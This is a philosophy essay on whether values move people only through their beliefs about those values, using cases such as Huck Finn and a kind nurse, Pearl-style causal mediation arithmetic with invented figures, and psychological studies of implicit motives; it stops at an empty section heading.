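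Holton's stronger point is that other examples are lacking. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had also mentioned Neoptolemus, who tricks a man out of his bow in a play by Sophocles and later gives it back, and Oskar Schindler as Steven Spielberg's film portrays him. But Neoptolemus knows all along that lying is dishonourable. And Thomas Keneally, who interviewed many people who had known Schindler for the book on which the film is based, writes that the persecution of Kraków's Jews disgusted Schindler from early on. Arpaly has said that it doesn't matter whether Twain meant Huck this way. That is a fair reply if the question is whether such a boy is possible, but a defender whose claim is about real people can reasonably ask for real cases.

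The defender can also say that Huck's sympathy kept him from speaking and that his kindness, the higher-order property, added nothing. They can give the same reply in every case that follows. But arguments that kindness has no effect of its own tend to count against beliefs as well. The reply also concedes that the feelings and habits that make up a person's values can move that person without their knowing it.

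### People who do not think they are kind

Arpaly also describes a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* in people's faces and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping other students with their work. If he thinks he is as selfish as his principles require, he has a false belief about his values and acts contrary to it.

Ted, a character in Arpaly's later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, is a less useful example here. He suspects that he isn't very moral because he drinks and gambles. When his friend Clarissa is in crisis, he buys her a drink to help her relax and talk about it, although he thinks drinking is immoral. So he does a good thing without believing that it is right. But he also says, sincerely, that he wants his friends to be happy and doesn't want people to be miserable. He knows what he cares about but doesn't call it morality, so a defender of the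 belief-only claim can accept the whole story.

The most ordinary case is a kind person who has never considered whether they are kind. Suppose a nurse always sits down before giving a patient bad news, because she can see that the patient is frightened. If someone asked whether she was kind, she would have to think about it.

Holton would expect hidden kindness like this to be rare. Most people want to think well of themselves, so somebody with good motives will usually notice them and take some credit. That seems right, and it may explain why convincing examples are hard to find. But the belief-only claim covers every effect of a value, so a few exceptions are enough to refute it. And if the nurse notices her kindness only after years of sitting down with patients, her belief that she is kind can't explain why she sat with them during those years.

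Another objection is that a kindness the nurse doesn't know about would be an accident. Zoë Johnson King has defended a principle like this, that people do something accidentally if they have no idea they are doing it. Holton replies that to turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists have no idea they do this, but they have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to, so it isn't an accident. Holton doesn't think Huck is like the cyclist, because Huck notices what he is doing and agonises over it. But small signs of respect or disrespect may well work this way, and the nurse's sitting down could be one of them.

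Some of this debate is about who deserves praise. Sliwa (2016) argues that an action has moral worth only if the person cares about doing what is right and knows that the action is right. On that view the nurse may deserve less credit than if she had thought about it, but it doesn't follow that her kindness had less effect on what she did.

Arpaly's later paper compares Diana, who cares about doing whatever is right, with Deirdre, who cares directly about things like other people's welfare. A clever book persuades both of them that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses. A similar test can be applied to the nurse. Suppose a colleague persuades her that she is a cold person. If she has been kind only because she believed she was a kind person, she should now become less considerate. If she still sits down with frightened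 patients, something other than that belief was moving her.

Some people would fail the adapted test. Arpaly discusses Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who takes up good works after a long illness, sewing clothes for the poor and feeding tramps in her kitchen, but loses interest in orphans as soon as she has a new lover. Arpaly suggests that she was in love with the romance of morality. The belief-only claim fits her quite well, but it must also account for the nurse's case.

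### Children and animals

Suppose a two-year-old sees her brother crying and gives him her biscuit. She probably has no concept of a value, so she can't believe that she values his comfort. The same goes for a dog that won't leave its owner's sickbed.

A defender might say that neither of them has any values yet. Frankfurt took this sort of view when he counted animals and very young children as wantons, and on Watson's account a value requires a judgement that something is good. But at some age the girl will start to think of herself as someone who cares about her brother. If she comforts him in the same way before and after, and his crying upsets her just as much, it would be odd if her concern suddenly began to work through a belief about herself.

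Alternatively, one could say that small children and animals have simple beliefs about value. In *Evaluative Beliefs First*, Bramble defends the view that each of us has only one basic desire, which is for things to go better rather than worse. Every other desire combines this one with a belief that some particular thing would be good. Animals want things, so on this view they must have such beliefs. Bramble accepts this, and suggests that an animal in pain has some awareness, "possibly hazy", that something awful is going on. It doesn't need anything like a human language to have this thought.

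It is debatable whether that counts as a belief. If it does, Bramble can be answered by someone who holds the some-belief claim, on which every effect of a value passes through some belief. But the animal's thought is about its pain, and the girl's might be about her brother's tears. Neither thought is about what the thinker values, so neither supports the belief-only claim.

### Desire as an experience of value

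Wright thought that moral facts affect the world only through somebody's awareness of them. Graham Oddie agrees that values affect people through a kind of awareness, but denies that this awareness has to be a belief. *Value, reality, and desire* (Oddie 2005) argues that facts about value don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and that they literally cause things to happen. They do this through desires, which Oddie takes to be experiences of value, as Chappell (2007) explains in a review also called *Value, Reality and Desire*. On this view, if someone wants a thing, it seems good to them, much as a rose seems red.

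Oddie develops the idea in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), where he distinguishes judging that something is good from its seeming good. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a third glass of wine can still seem good to someone who has concluded that drinking it would be a mistake. People can also believe that something is good without its seeming good to them, for instance when they take a friend's word that a film is good but have no wish to see it.

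```
Wright:  goodness of honesty  →  belief that honesty is good             →  action
Oddie:   goodness of honesty  →  desire (honesty's seeming good)   →  action
```

On Oddie's view, the experience can give a person a reason to form the belief, but the person can act before forming it. The view is about the goodness of honesty, not Ruth's honesty, but it also applies to her. If honesty seems good to her, she can act on that without any opinion about what she values, just as a person can pick out the red rose without thinking "I am having an experience of red."

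Chappell raises two apparent counterexamples to Oddie's claim that wanting something is experiencing it as good. Iago sees Othello's goodness and hates him for it, and Milton's Satan apparently wants evil because it is evil. Oddie replies that Satan can want what he *believes* to be evil but not what he experiences as evil. Chappell is not convinced, and suggests that Oddie retreat to the claim that wanting something is *typically* experiencing it as good. This would weaken Oddie's theory somewhat, but typical cases are enough to challenge the claim that values act only through beliefs about them.

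Lauria and Deonna, summarising a chapter by Lauren Ashwell, mention another problem for Oddie's account. When we want another glass of wine, it seems good and we also feel drawn towards it, and the account may leave out this second feature. But feeling drawn to something is no more a belief than an appearance is, so the objection doesn't much help a defender of the belief-only claim.

A more useful reply is that appearances of value might move people even if nothing has any value. Oddie says his view of desire is compatible with this. If so, the view by itself doesn't show that goodness ever causes anything. It does show how goodness could affect people without a belief about it, provided that goodness exists and affects what people want. To support those two conditions, we need the more controversial claims of Oddie's book.

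### Being rational without thinking about it

Ralph Wedgwood's *The normative force of reasoning* (2006) offers a different kind of case. It treats reasoning as a process in which one mental event causes another, but not every such process is reasoning. For example, the premises of an argument might remind someone of a song that happens to include the conclusion, and they might start believing it because the tune is catchy. Wedgwood's account of how reasoning differs from such processes requires some normative facts (facts about what people ought to think or do) to have effects.

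Suppose Ruth believes that if Tomas is at work, his car is in the car park, and that he is at work. Normally she would conclude that his car is there. But if she has just walked through an empty car park, she will give up one of these beliefs instead. She does this without thinking about rationality at all, and without believing anything like "It would be irrational to draw this conclusion."

*Unnatural Normativity?*, McPherson's review of Wedgwood's book *The Nature of Normativity*, explains why Wedgwood thinks people like Ruth respond to something normative. Many different things could make it wrong to draw a conclusion. Ruth might have a separate disposition for each, but then having exactly the right set would be a fluke. It is more plausible that she is sensitive to their common feature, that they defeat the inference.

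The defender of the belief-only claim needs the premise that only a belief about a property lets people respond to what its different realizers have in common. But if Wedgwood is right, Ruth responds to what the various defeating facts have in common without any belief about defeat.

But Wedgwood concedes that Ruth's disposition might in principle be described in purely psychological terms, with an extremely long list of the things that would make her hold back. McPherson points out that being rational might then just consist in having the dispositions on the list. A critic could renew the dispute about realizers by saying that Ruth responds to the empty car park, and would respond to other things in other cases, but never to defeat as such.

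The defender could also say that Ruth does have the missing belief, because nobody can draw a conclusion without at least tacitly believing that it follows. Some philosophers think that reasoning requires such a belief. Many others reject the idea because of a story by Lewis Carroll.

### Carroll's tortoise

In Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises about the sides of a triangle but won't accept the conclusion that obviously follows. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise, but asks why he should accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles adds a fourth premise of the same kind, and the process never ends. The usual lesson is that at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and that no number of extra beliefs about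 what follows from what can replace that step.

There is a similar problem for the belief-only claim:

1. According to the claim, Ruth's honesty affects what she does only through her belief "I value honesty."
2. That belief won't move her unless she cares about living up to her values.
3. Caring about living up to one's values is itself a value. So, according to the claim, it affects what Ruth does only through another belief, "I care about living up to my values."
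4. That belief won't move her unless she cares about living up to *this* value, and so on without end.

In a 1995 paper, "Practical Tortoise Raising", Simon Blackburn made the related argument that agreeing to more and more facts is never enough by itself to make someone decide to do something. Neither Carroll nor Blackburn applies the argument to people's beliefs about their own values, so the version about Ruth extends theirs.

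The defender might reject the second step and say that if Ruth really values honesty, she already wants to be honest, so her belief needs no help from any further caring. But then this want moves her, and since it is part of her honesty, her honesty acts on her directly, which the claim denies.

Even if Ruth tacitly has the whole infinite series of beliefs, each belief needs another piece of caring before it can have any effect, and adding more beliefs never supplies that caring. Having infinitely many tacit beliefs may not be a problem in itself, since most people tacitly believe that two is greater than one, that three is greater than one, and so on forever.

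A better way to stop the regress is to say that people naturally act on some of their beliefs. Broome notes that when we believe we ought to do something, we are mostly disposed to intend to do it. Someone who comes to believe she ought to take a break simply finds herself intending to take one. Ruth might have a similar disposition to act on her beliefs about her values, and it could work without any belief about the disposition. Bramble's theory also makes an exception, since the basic desire for things to go better isn't a belief and doesn't contain one. Bramble thinks only creatures with thoughts about good and bad can have this desire, but those thoughts are about things like pleasure and pain, not about the desire itself.

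Either answer stops the regress, but only by allowing something to move Ruth without her having a belief about it. If that thing is one of her values, the belief-only claim is false. The defender can say it isn't a value, only a fact about how people work. But if people can have an automatic disposition to go from "I value honesty" to telling the truth, they could presumably also have one to go from "This invoice is wrong" to telling the client. The regress doesn't prove that anyone has this second disposition, but it removes the main reason for thinking no one could.

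### Is there always a tacit belief?

The defender's main reply to these cases is that the agent does have the missing belief but has never put it into words. People certainly have beliefs like this. Ruth has believed for years that her desk weighs less than the building it stands in, though she has never thought about it. In the same way, the nurse may believe that she is kind, and Huck may believe that he values Jim's freedom.

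To test this, we need something that the belief would explain and kindness alone wouldn't. If the nurse tacitly believes that she is kind, she should be surprised when someone calls her cold, and she should expect to be good at sitting with a difficult patient. Some kind people would pass these tests, and we could reasonably credit them with the belief. The student with *Atlas Shrugged* probably wouldn't pass, and the two-year-old certainly wouldn't.

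Even when someone has an unconscious belief, it can be very hard to say what it is. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that Huck has unconsciously recognised Jim as a person. In the last part of the novel, a family is holding Jim prisoner in a cabin, and Huck joins his friend Tom Sawyer in turning the rescue into an elaborate game. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats that bite him. Huck never objects that this is cruel. Clarke suggests that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he had only come to think that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. This explains the lie as well as Arpaly's account does.

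Clarke's argument makes it hard for either side to use Huck's case with much confidence. If we can't tell what Huck unconsciously thinks of Jim, we can't be sure that he has no beliefs about his own values. But the defender needs more than this uncertainty, because neither Clarke nor Arpaly explains the lie by a belief about what Huck values, and adding one wouldn't explain anything more.

The defender could say that Huck's upbringing keeps the belief from affecting what he says about himself. Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, similarly says that anyone who has a concept is disposed to use it rationally, and that when people fail to do so, something has interfered. McPherson uses an example to show where this can go wrong. Suppose Aphrodite has the right disposition for using the word "or", but other dispositions always interfere, so that she uses it roughly as everyone else uses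 "and". McPherson finds it more plausible that she lacks the concept. For the same reason, if a belief never affects what Huck says about himself or expects of himself, there is little point in saying that he has it.

A defender of the claim could instead give up these tests and count any disposition to act as a belief. Huck's inability to betray Jim would then be his belief that he values Jim, and the girl's readiness to hand over her biscuit would be her belief that she values her brother's comfort. No case could count against the claim, but only because it would be true by definition. It would mean that people's values affect what they do only through their dispositions to act on them, which nobody denies.

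This defence would also take away the claim's main practical consequence, that an honest and accurate self-report would leave out nothing that a person's values contribute. If someone had asked Huck about his values on his way back to the raft, he would have said that he was no good and that it was useless for him to try to do right. If he also tacitly believed that he valued Jim's freedom, he couldn't have reported that belief and would probably have denied it.

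### Which claims do the cases refute?

The cases differ in which claims they count against. The table is based on the assumption that a value and its realizer can both be causes, as they can on Woodward's difference-making account.

| Case | Belief that is missing | Beliefs that may still play a part | Claims it refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huck, as Arpaly reads him | "I value Jim's freedom" | "These men will take Jim" | Belief-only, idleness |
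| The nurse | "I am kind" | "This patient is frightened" | Belief-only, idleness |
| The two-year-old | Any belief about her values | "He is crying" | Belief-only, idleness |
| Oddie's experiences of value | "Honesty is good" and "I value honesty" | None between the value and the desire | All three, if Oddie is right |
| Ruth and the car park | "It would be irrational to conclude this" | "There are no cars here" | Belief-only and idleness, as claims about rationality |

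The nurse is the best of these cases against the belief-only claim. Her case doesn't depend on how we read a novel, as Huck's does, and unlike the two-year-old, she is clearly the sort of person who has values. Her case does assume that people like her exist, which seems very likely, though a story can't establish it.

The some-belief claim holds in most of the cases, because nearly everyone in them needs ordinary beliefs to act. Only Oddie's view directly contradicts it, and that view is controversial. But the nurse's belief that her patient is frightened doesn't fully explain what she does, because a less kind nurse could have the same belief and stay standing. Some of the difference between them probably lies in what they want and feel.

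The idleness claim is harder to refute than the table suggests. According to this claim, a belief about a value causes the effects that people credit to the value. The nurse has no such belief, so it can't have caused her to sit down. But someone who thinks that only realizers have effects will say that her feelings for her patients led her to sit down, not her kindness as such, and the example can't settle whether that is right.

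A defender of the belief-only claim can say the same thing, and the claim is then consistent with all five cases. But the defender has to accept that the nurse's feelings for her patients affect how she treats them, whatever she believes about herself. To predict how she would treat the next patient, we would still need to know about those feelings, and asking her whether she is kind might not be a good way to find out.

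## When does a belief about a value screen off the value itself?

Suppose we knew exactly what the nurse believes about herself. Would we still need to know about her feelings to predict what she does? This is partly a statistical question, and the answer depends on whether her belief screens off her kindness from her conduct, as tar screens off smoking from cancer.

Researchers can look for evidence for the belief-only claim by checking whether a belief about a value screens off the value in their data. But screening off alone doesn't show whether the value acts through the belief or has no effect at all. It also may not appear in the data when researchers know only what people say they believe.

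### A thousand overcharged clients

Imagine a thousand managers who each find, as Ruth did, that they have overcharged a client who hasn't noticed. Let V mean that a manager values honesty, B that she believes she values it, and A that she tells the client. P(A | B) is the probability that a manager tells the client, given that she believes she values honesty.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in a book that came out in 1956, after his death. By his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) sets out, B screens off V from A when

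```
P(A | B, V) = P(A | B)
```

For the belief to make the value completely uninformative, the same must be true of managers who lack the belief. Here are some made-up numbers that meet both conditions:

| Managers | Number | Chance of telling the client | Number who tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value honesty and believe they do | 450 | 0.8 | 360 |
| Value honesty but don't believe they do | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
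| Don't value honesty but believe they do | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Don't value honesty and don't believe they do | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

Of the 500 managers who value honesty, 90 per cent believe they do, compared with 20 per cent of the other 500. The chance of telling the client in each half is therefore

```
P(A | V)     = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73
P(A | not V) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24
```

Knowing whether a manager values honesty is very useful to someone who knows nothing else about her. But the chance is 0.8 for managers who have the belief and 0.1 for those who lack it, whether or not they value honesty.

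Beakley quotes a stricter definition from Wesley Salmon, which adds that P(A | B) must differ from P(A | V). Without this condition, a value and a belief that always occurred together would screen each other off. The numbers above meet it, since 0.8 differs from 0.73.

The comparison depends on the 150 managers whose belief doesn't match their value. Beakley points out that no such comparison is possible between a higher-order property and its realizer. If Ruth's distress at other people's troubles is enough to make her generous, then nobody has the distress without the generosity, and the probability of an act given the distress alone is undefined. Block writes of mental properties being "screened off" by physical ones, but such statistics can't settle that dispute. They can only help to compare a belief about a value with the value and its realizer taken together.

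### Four ways to get the same numbers

Reichenbach noticed that two kinds of causal structure typically produce screening off. One is a chain, such as smoking, tar and cancer, and the other is a common cause. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings on a storm, so barometer readings help to predict storms. But for someone who already knows the pressure, the reading adds nothing. If the pressure falls but the mercury stays up because the barometer is broken, a storm is just as likely.

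At least four structures could lie behind the figures for the managers:

```
Chain:            value → belief → act
Common cause:     value ← belief → act
Upbringing:       value ← upbringing → belief → act
Reversed chain:   act → belief → value
```

Only the first structure fits the belief-only claim, in which the value causes the action through the belief. In the second, believing that she values honesty leads a manager to tell the client and also, over time, to care about honesty. Of the 550 managers with the belief, 450 (82 per cent) value honesty, compared with 50 of the 450 without it (11 per cent). The table would be the same if the belief came first and gave managers these chances of acquiring the value. The third structure is the earlier case of Ruth's upbringing. In the fourth, a manager tells the client for some other reason, concludes that she must value honesty, and then comes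 to value it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chain, the common cause and the reversed chain all imply the same independence relations between variables, so probabilities alone can't identify the right one. But Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory, proved in 1988 that the probabilities do determine the causal diagram if researchers know the order in which the variables occur, there are no hidden common causes, and some further assumptions hold.

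That helps with the fourth structure, since researchers can ask about the belief before the manager finds the mistake. It helps less with the others, because people's values and their beliefs about those values develop over the same years, and upbringing is the sort of common cause that a study is likely to miss.

### Changing a value instead of observing it

A more reliable way to tell these structures apart is to change something. If someone moves the mercury in the barometer by hand, no storm follows. In Pearl's notation, P(A | V) is the chance of the act among people who happen to have the value, while P(A | do(V)) is the chance of the act if something from outside gives people the value. The two can be quite different:

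| | Chain | Common cause, upbringing or reversed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who happen to value honesty | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Managers who happen not to | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Everyone, after an intervention gives them the value | 0.73 | 0.485 |
| Everyone, after an intervention removes it | 0.24 | 0.485 |

The figure of 0.485 is the overall share of the thousand managers who tell the client. If the value has no effect, giving it to managers or taking it away does not change that share.

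The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the conditions Woodward proposed for a change to count as an intervention. The intervention alone must determine whether a person has the value. Neither the intervention nor its causes may affect the act by a route that bypasses the value. The intervention must also leave the act's other causes unchanged, except those that lie between the value and the act.

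Suppose a firm runs a workshop to make managers care more about honesty. If the speaker also describes a company that went bankrupt after overcharging its clients, fear may lead some managers to admit that they overcharged a client. If attendance is voluntary, the careful managers may sign up, and they might have told the client anyway. In either case, a difference between attendees and non-attendees would not show the effect of valuing honesty.

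### How much of the effect goes through the belief?

So far, the value has had no effect except through the belief. Suppose instead that it also moves people directly, perhaps by making them uncomfortable when they look at the wrong figure. As before, 90 per cent of those who value honesty and 20 per cent of the others believe they do, but now the chance of telling the client depends on both:

| | Believes she values honesty | Doesn't believe it |
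|---|---|---|
| **Values honesty** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Doesn't value honesty** | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The belief no longer screens off the value, because within each column the value makes a difference of 0.3. Overall, 85 per cent of the managers who value honesty tell the client, compared with 20 per cent of the others, so the total effect is 0.65. (This assumes that nothing else affects both the value and the act.)

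In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) shows how to divide a total like this between the two routes. He starts with a discrimination case in which an American court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". For the managers, what Pearl calls the natural direct effect is what would happen if those who don't value honesty came to value it but kept their existing beliefs about themselves. The natural indirect effect is what would happen if they still didn't value honesty but acquired the beliefs they would have had if they did.

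If there are no hidden common causes, Pearl's formulas for the two effects are as follows, where Σ means adding up the results for people with the belief and people without it:

```
direct   = Σ [P(A | V, b) − P(A | not V, b)] × P(b | not V)
         = (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.2 + (0.4 − 0.1) × 0.8
         = 0.30

indirect = Σ P(A | not V, b) × [P(b | V) − P(b | not V)]
         = 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.2) + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.8)
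         = 0.35
```

The two effects add up to 0.65, so a little over half of the total goes through the belief. The belief-only claim implies a direct effect of zero, and the idleness claim implies that both are zero.

The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose managers tell the client with probability 0.9 if they have both the value and the belief, and 0.1 otherwise. The total effect is 0.72, but the formulas give a direct effect of 0.16 and an indirect effect of zero. The remaining 0.56 comes from the value and the belief acting together. A researcher who saw only the indirect effect might conclude that the belief doesn't matter, even though the value has no effect without it in this example.

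Pearl gives a similar example of a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because without the drug he would take no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. But if a doctor made him take aspirin whether or not he was on the drug, the drug would make a difference. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect. The controlled effect is more useful for testing the belief-only claim, which says that the value makes no difference among people with the same belief, whatever that belief is.

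A total effect of zero can also be misleading. Suppose that valuing honesty directly adds 0.14 to the probability that a manager admits a mistake, but believing that she values honesty makes her complacent and lowers that probability by 0.2. If valuing honesty raises the probability that she holds this belief by 0.7, its effect through the belief is 0.7 × −0.2 = −0.14. The total effect is then zero, even though the value affects her behavior both directly and through the belief.

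Natural effects also raise a practical problem. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the interventions it describes. Here, a researcher would have to make a manager value honesty while leaving her with the belief she would have had without that value. Nobody can observe that belief once she has the value. Pearl shows that researchers can still estimate the average effect if they randomly assign both the cause and the mediator, here the value and the belief. But they must also assume that, among people who are alike in certain measured ways, what people would believe is unrelated to how they would act with each combination of value and belief.

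### When something else produces the belief

Suppose an experimenter gives the value to a random half of the managers. If the belief and the act share a cause other than the value, comparing managers who have the same belief can be a badly misleading way to test whether the value still affects the act.

Suppose managers believe they value honesty if they value it, had strict parents, or both. Half had strict parents, whether or not they value honesty. Among managers with the belief, those with strict parents tell the client 90 per cent of the time and the rest 30 per cent. Valuing honesty has no direct effect on whether they tell the client.

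Half of the believers who value honesty had strict parents, so 60 per cent of them tell the client. The believers who don't value honesty must all have had strict parents, because otherwise they wouldn't have the belief, so 90 per cent of them tell the client. Among believers, valuing honesty therefore seems to make people less honest, although it has no direct effect. Statisticians call this collider bias, because the arrows from the value and the parents meet at the belief.

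Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) show in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* that if the cause is random and affects the mediator, the mediator screens it off exactly when the whole effect goes through the mediator and no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. So if the belief fails to screen off the value in such an experiment, either the value has a direct effect or a hidden factor, such as strict parents, influences both the belief and the outcome. The failure alone doesn't show which.

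A positive result is more informative, but it depends on assumptions that people who disagree about values may not share. One is that the belief doesn't affect the value, which is false if Taylor is right that people's descriptions of their values help shape those values. Another is that separate effects don't cancel exactly. And if the value isn't randomly assigned, screening off can't rule out a hidden common cause of the value and the belief, such as Ruth's upbringing. Even under good conditions, the test needs a lot of people. In simulations by Huber and colleagues, it performed well with samples of a few thousand.

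Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, offer a test that allows for hidden causes of the mediator. They test the "sharp null of full mediation", the hypothesis that the cause affects the outcome only through the mediator for *every* person, not just on average. The belief-only claim is also sharp in this sense. Valuing honesty might make one manager phone the client at once and another wait to double-check the figures. If these direct effects balanced out, their average would be zero, but the claim would still be false.

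Kwon and Roth's main example is an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most of the men taking part underestimated how many other men approved of women working outside the home. The experimenters told a random group the true figure, then let all the men choose between signing their wives up for a job-search service and taking a gift card. Over the next few months, the wives of the men who were told the figure were more likely to apply for jobs. Kwon and Roth ask whether the service explains the whole difference.

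If the information affected job applications only through use of the service, and never put anyone off the service, then the informed group should not contain more women who applied for jobs without using it. It did contain more, so the information must also have worked in some other way. Among women whose husbands would not have signed up with or without the information, it led an estimated 11 per cent or more to apply for jobs.

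Because the test assumes less, it can miss a large direct effect. In the example where 0.30 of the effect is direct, 4 per cent of the managers who value honesty both tell the client and lack the belief that they value honesty, compared with 8 per cent of the others. The test's other comparisons are also consistent with the belief-only claim, so the test wouldn't reject it. Kwon and Roth prove that their comparisons use all the relevant information in such data, so a researcher would need either a further assumption or a better experiment to detect the direct effect.

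### Reports of beliefs

All of these methods need to know what people believe, but researchers usually have only what people say. Suppose, in the original example where the belief screens off the value completely, that 80 per cent of managers with the belief say that they value honesty, and so do 20 per cent of those without it. Call this report R. Here is what happens among the managers who say yes:

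| | Say they value honesty | Of these, believe it | Tell the client | P(A) given R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value honesty | 370 | 360 | 289 | 0.78 |
| Don't value honesty | 160 | 80 | 72 | 0.45 |

Two managers who give the same answer can therefore be very different. If a manager values honesty, her "yes" almost certainly reflects a real belief. If she doesn't, her "yes" is no better evidence of her belief than a coin toss. The value affects what she does only through her belief, so the belief screens it off. But her answer doesn't screen it off, because knowing whether she values honesty still helps a lot in predicting what she will do.

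Even if a value affects an act only through a belief, controlling for a noisy measurement of the belief leaves some association between the value and the act. Variation in the value can spread to the belief and then to the act, but measurement error doesn't spread in this way, as *The trouble with triples* notes. The same problem arises in genetics. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* derives how much association remains between a gene and a trait when the gene affects that trait only through another, and the measurement of the other trait is noisy. Any noise leaves some association after researchers control for the measurement. If noise makes up 20 per cent of the measurement's variation, a fifth of the original association remains.

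Using the managers' reports in place of their beliefs in Pearl's formulas would give a direct effect of 0.41 and an indirect effect of 0.13, when the true figures are zero and 0.49. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found the same kind of error in simulations, where random noise in a continuous mediator made its part of the effect look too small. So if people's reports fail to screen off their values, this may be evidence against the belief-only claim or may only show that the reports measure beliefs poorly.

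Better reports help, but more slowly than one might expect. If 95 per cent of managers with the belief said yes and only 5 per cent of the others did, then among those who said yes, the chance of telling the client would be 0.80 for managers with the value and 0.68 for those without it. Asking the less accurate question twice would have a similar effect, with chances of 0.80 and 0.66 among those who said yes both times. But this works only if the errors are independent, and someone who says yes to make a good impression will probably do so both times.

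A yes-or-no question about a belief can also fail to reveal screening off when everyone answers accurately. Suppose managers who are sure they value honesty tell the client 90 per cent of the time, and managers who only lean towards believing it tell the client half the time, whether or not they do value it. If two-thirds of the believers who value honesty are sure, but only a third of the believers who don't, the chance of telling the client is 0.77 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. The value still predicts what believers do, although it wouldn't if we also knew how strongly each of them held the belief.

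Honesty poses a special problem because it can affect the report as well as the act. Suppose managers who value honesty always report their beliefs truthfully, while nine in ten of the others say they value honesty, whatever they believe. Among those who say yes, the chance of telling the client is 0.80 with the value and 0.24 without it, a gap of 0.56, which is wider than the gap of 0.49 among all managers. Telling a researcher that she values honesty may also make a manager feel bound to act honestly, in which case the report is a cause of the act as well as evidence of a belief.

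### What a test would have to do

To test the belief-only claim, researchers would need to change both the value and the belief. The table shows how much each change should alter the chance of telling the client, using the numbers above:

| Change | Belief-only claim, with the value as a cause | Idleness claim | Direct effect as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people the value and let their beliefs follow | +0.49 | 0 | +0.65 |
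| Give people the value and keep their beliefs the same | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Give people the belief and keep their values the same | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.50 |

The experiment in the last row is easier to run than the other two, because it is easier to change what people think of themselves than what they care about. It is not enough on its own, though, since a positive result would fit all three views. The experiment in the middle row tests whether values act only through beliefs, and the one in the top row is needed to distinguish a value that acts this way from one that has no effect.

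A good experiment would therefore meet these requirements:

1. **Change the value while keeping the belief fixed.** Researchers could give everyone the same feedback about their honesty, but they would have to check that it left both groups equally convinced.
2. **Change the belief while keeping the value fixed.** False feedback might do this, unless people start to care more about honesty because someone has told them that they do.
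3. **Rule out common causes.** Assigning the value and the belief separately and at random would produce four groups and remove the influence of upbringing on both. Each change would still have to avoid affecting the act in some other way.
4. **Measure the belief accurately.** *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* says that the analysis requires variables without measurement error, but that surveys of attitudes and beliefs are likely to contain some. Researchers would need several questions, with answers on a scale, and an estimate of how much noise remained.

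They would also have to measure the value to know whether they had changed it or kept it fixed. They couldn't rely on asking people what they value, because the answer is at best evidence of what people believe they value. They would need another sign, such as how quickly a manager notices a misleading sentence in a contract, or whether she seems uneasy when she has to send the contract.

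## What do studies of people show about values and beliefs about values?

A proper test of the belief-only claim would change a value and the belief about that value separately, but none of the best-known studies of people does this. In some, psychologists measured both to see which predicts behaviour, and the results mostly count against the claim. In others, they changed what people think of themselves to see whether those people then acted differently. These results suggest that beliefs about oneself affect behaviour, which the claim requires but its opponents can also accept.

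### Stories and questionnaires

The psychologist David McClelland wanted to measure people's motives without asking about them. His work in the 1950s led to the Picture Story Exercise, in which people write a short story about each of several pictures, such as one of two women in a laboratory or one of a ship's captain. Coders then count how often the stories mention things like doing a task well, being close to someone or having power over others. McClelland and his colleagues developed the scoring rules by arousing a motive in some people and noting how their stories changed.

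In a questionnaire, people instead report directly how much they like a challenge or enjoy company. In 1989 McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that the stories measure *implicit* motives, which work without people's awareness, while questionnaires measure the motives that people attribute to themselves. *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (2009), a chapter, repeats their argument and notes that the two methods had given different results from the start.

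*Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined results from 56 samples, with a total of 6,151 people. The correlation between story and questionnaire measures, corrected for noise in both, was 0.13, so each accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for close relationships and 0.04 for power. These three figures are too close together to show a real difference, although the correlation for power may be lower because people are reluctant to admit that they want it.

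Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.21 to 0.61, and chance explains only part of that spread. Thrash and Elliot (2002) question whether the two kinds of motive are independent. Among their 167 students, the average correlation was 0.17, and the two measures agreed more closely for students who felt they acted from their own choices. So some people may know their motives fairly well.

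The studies bear on the belief-only claim only if values are patterns of wanting, noticing and enjoying. If valuing achievement is such a pattern, then taking pleasure in difficult tasks is a large part of it, and the questionnaire comes closer to measuring the belief "I value achievement." Calling an implicit motive a value may still seem odd, since Köllner and Schultheiss classify people's values as explicit, along with their beliefs and goals, and Watson would probably agree with them.

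### Which measure predicts what people do?

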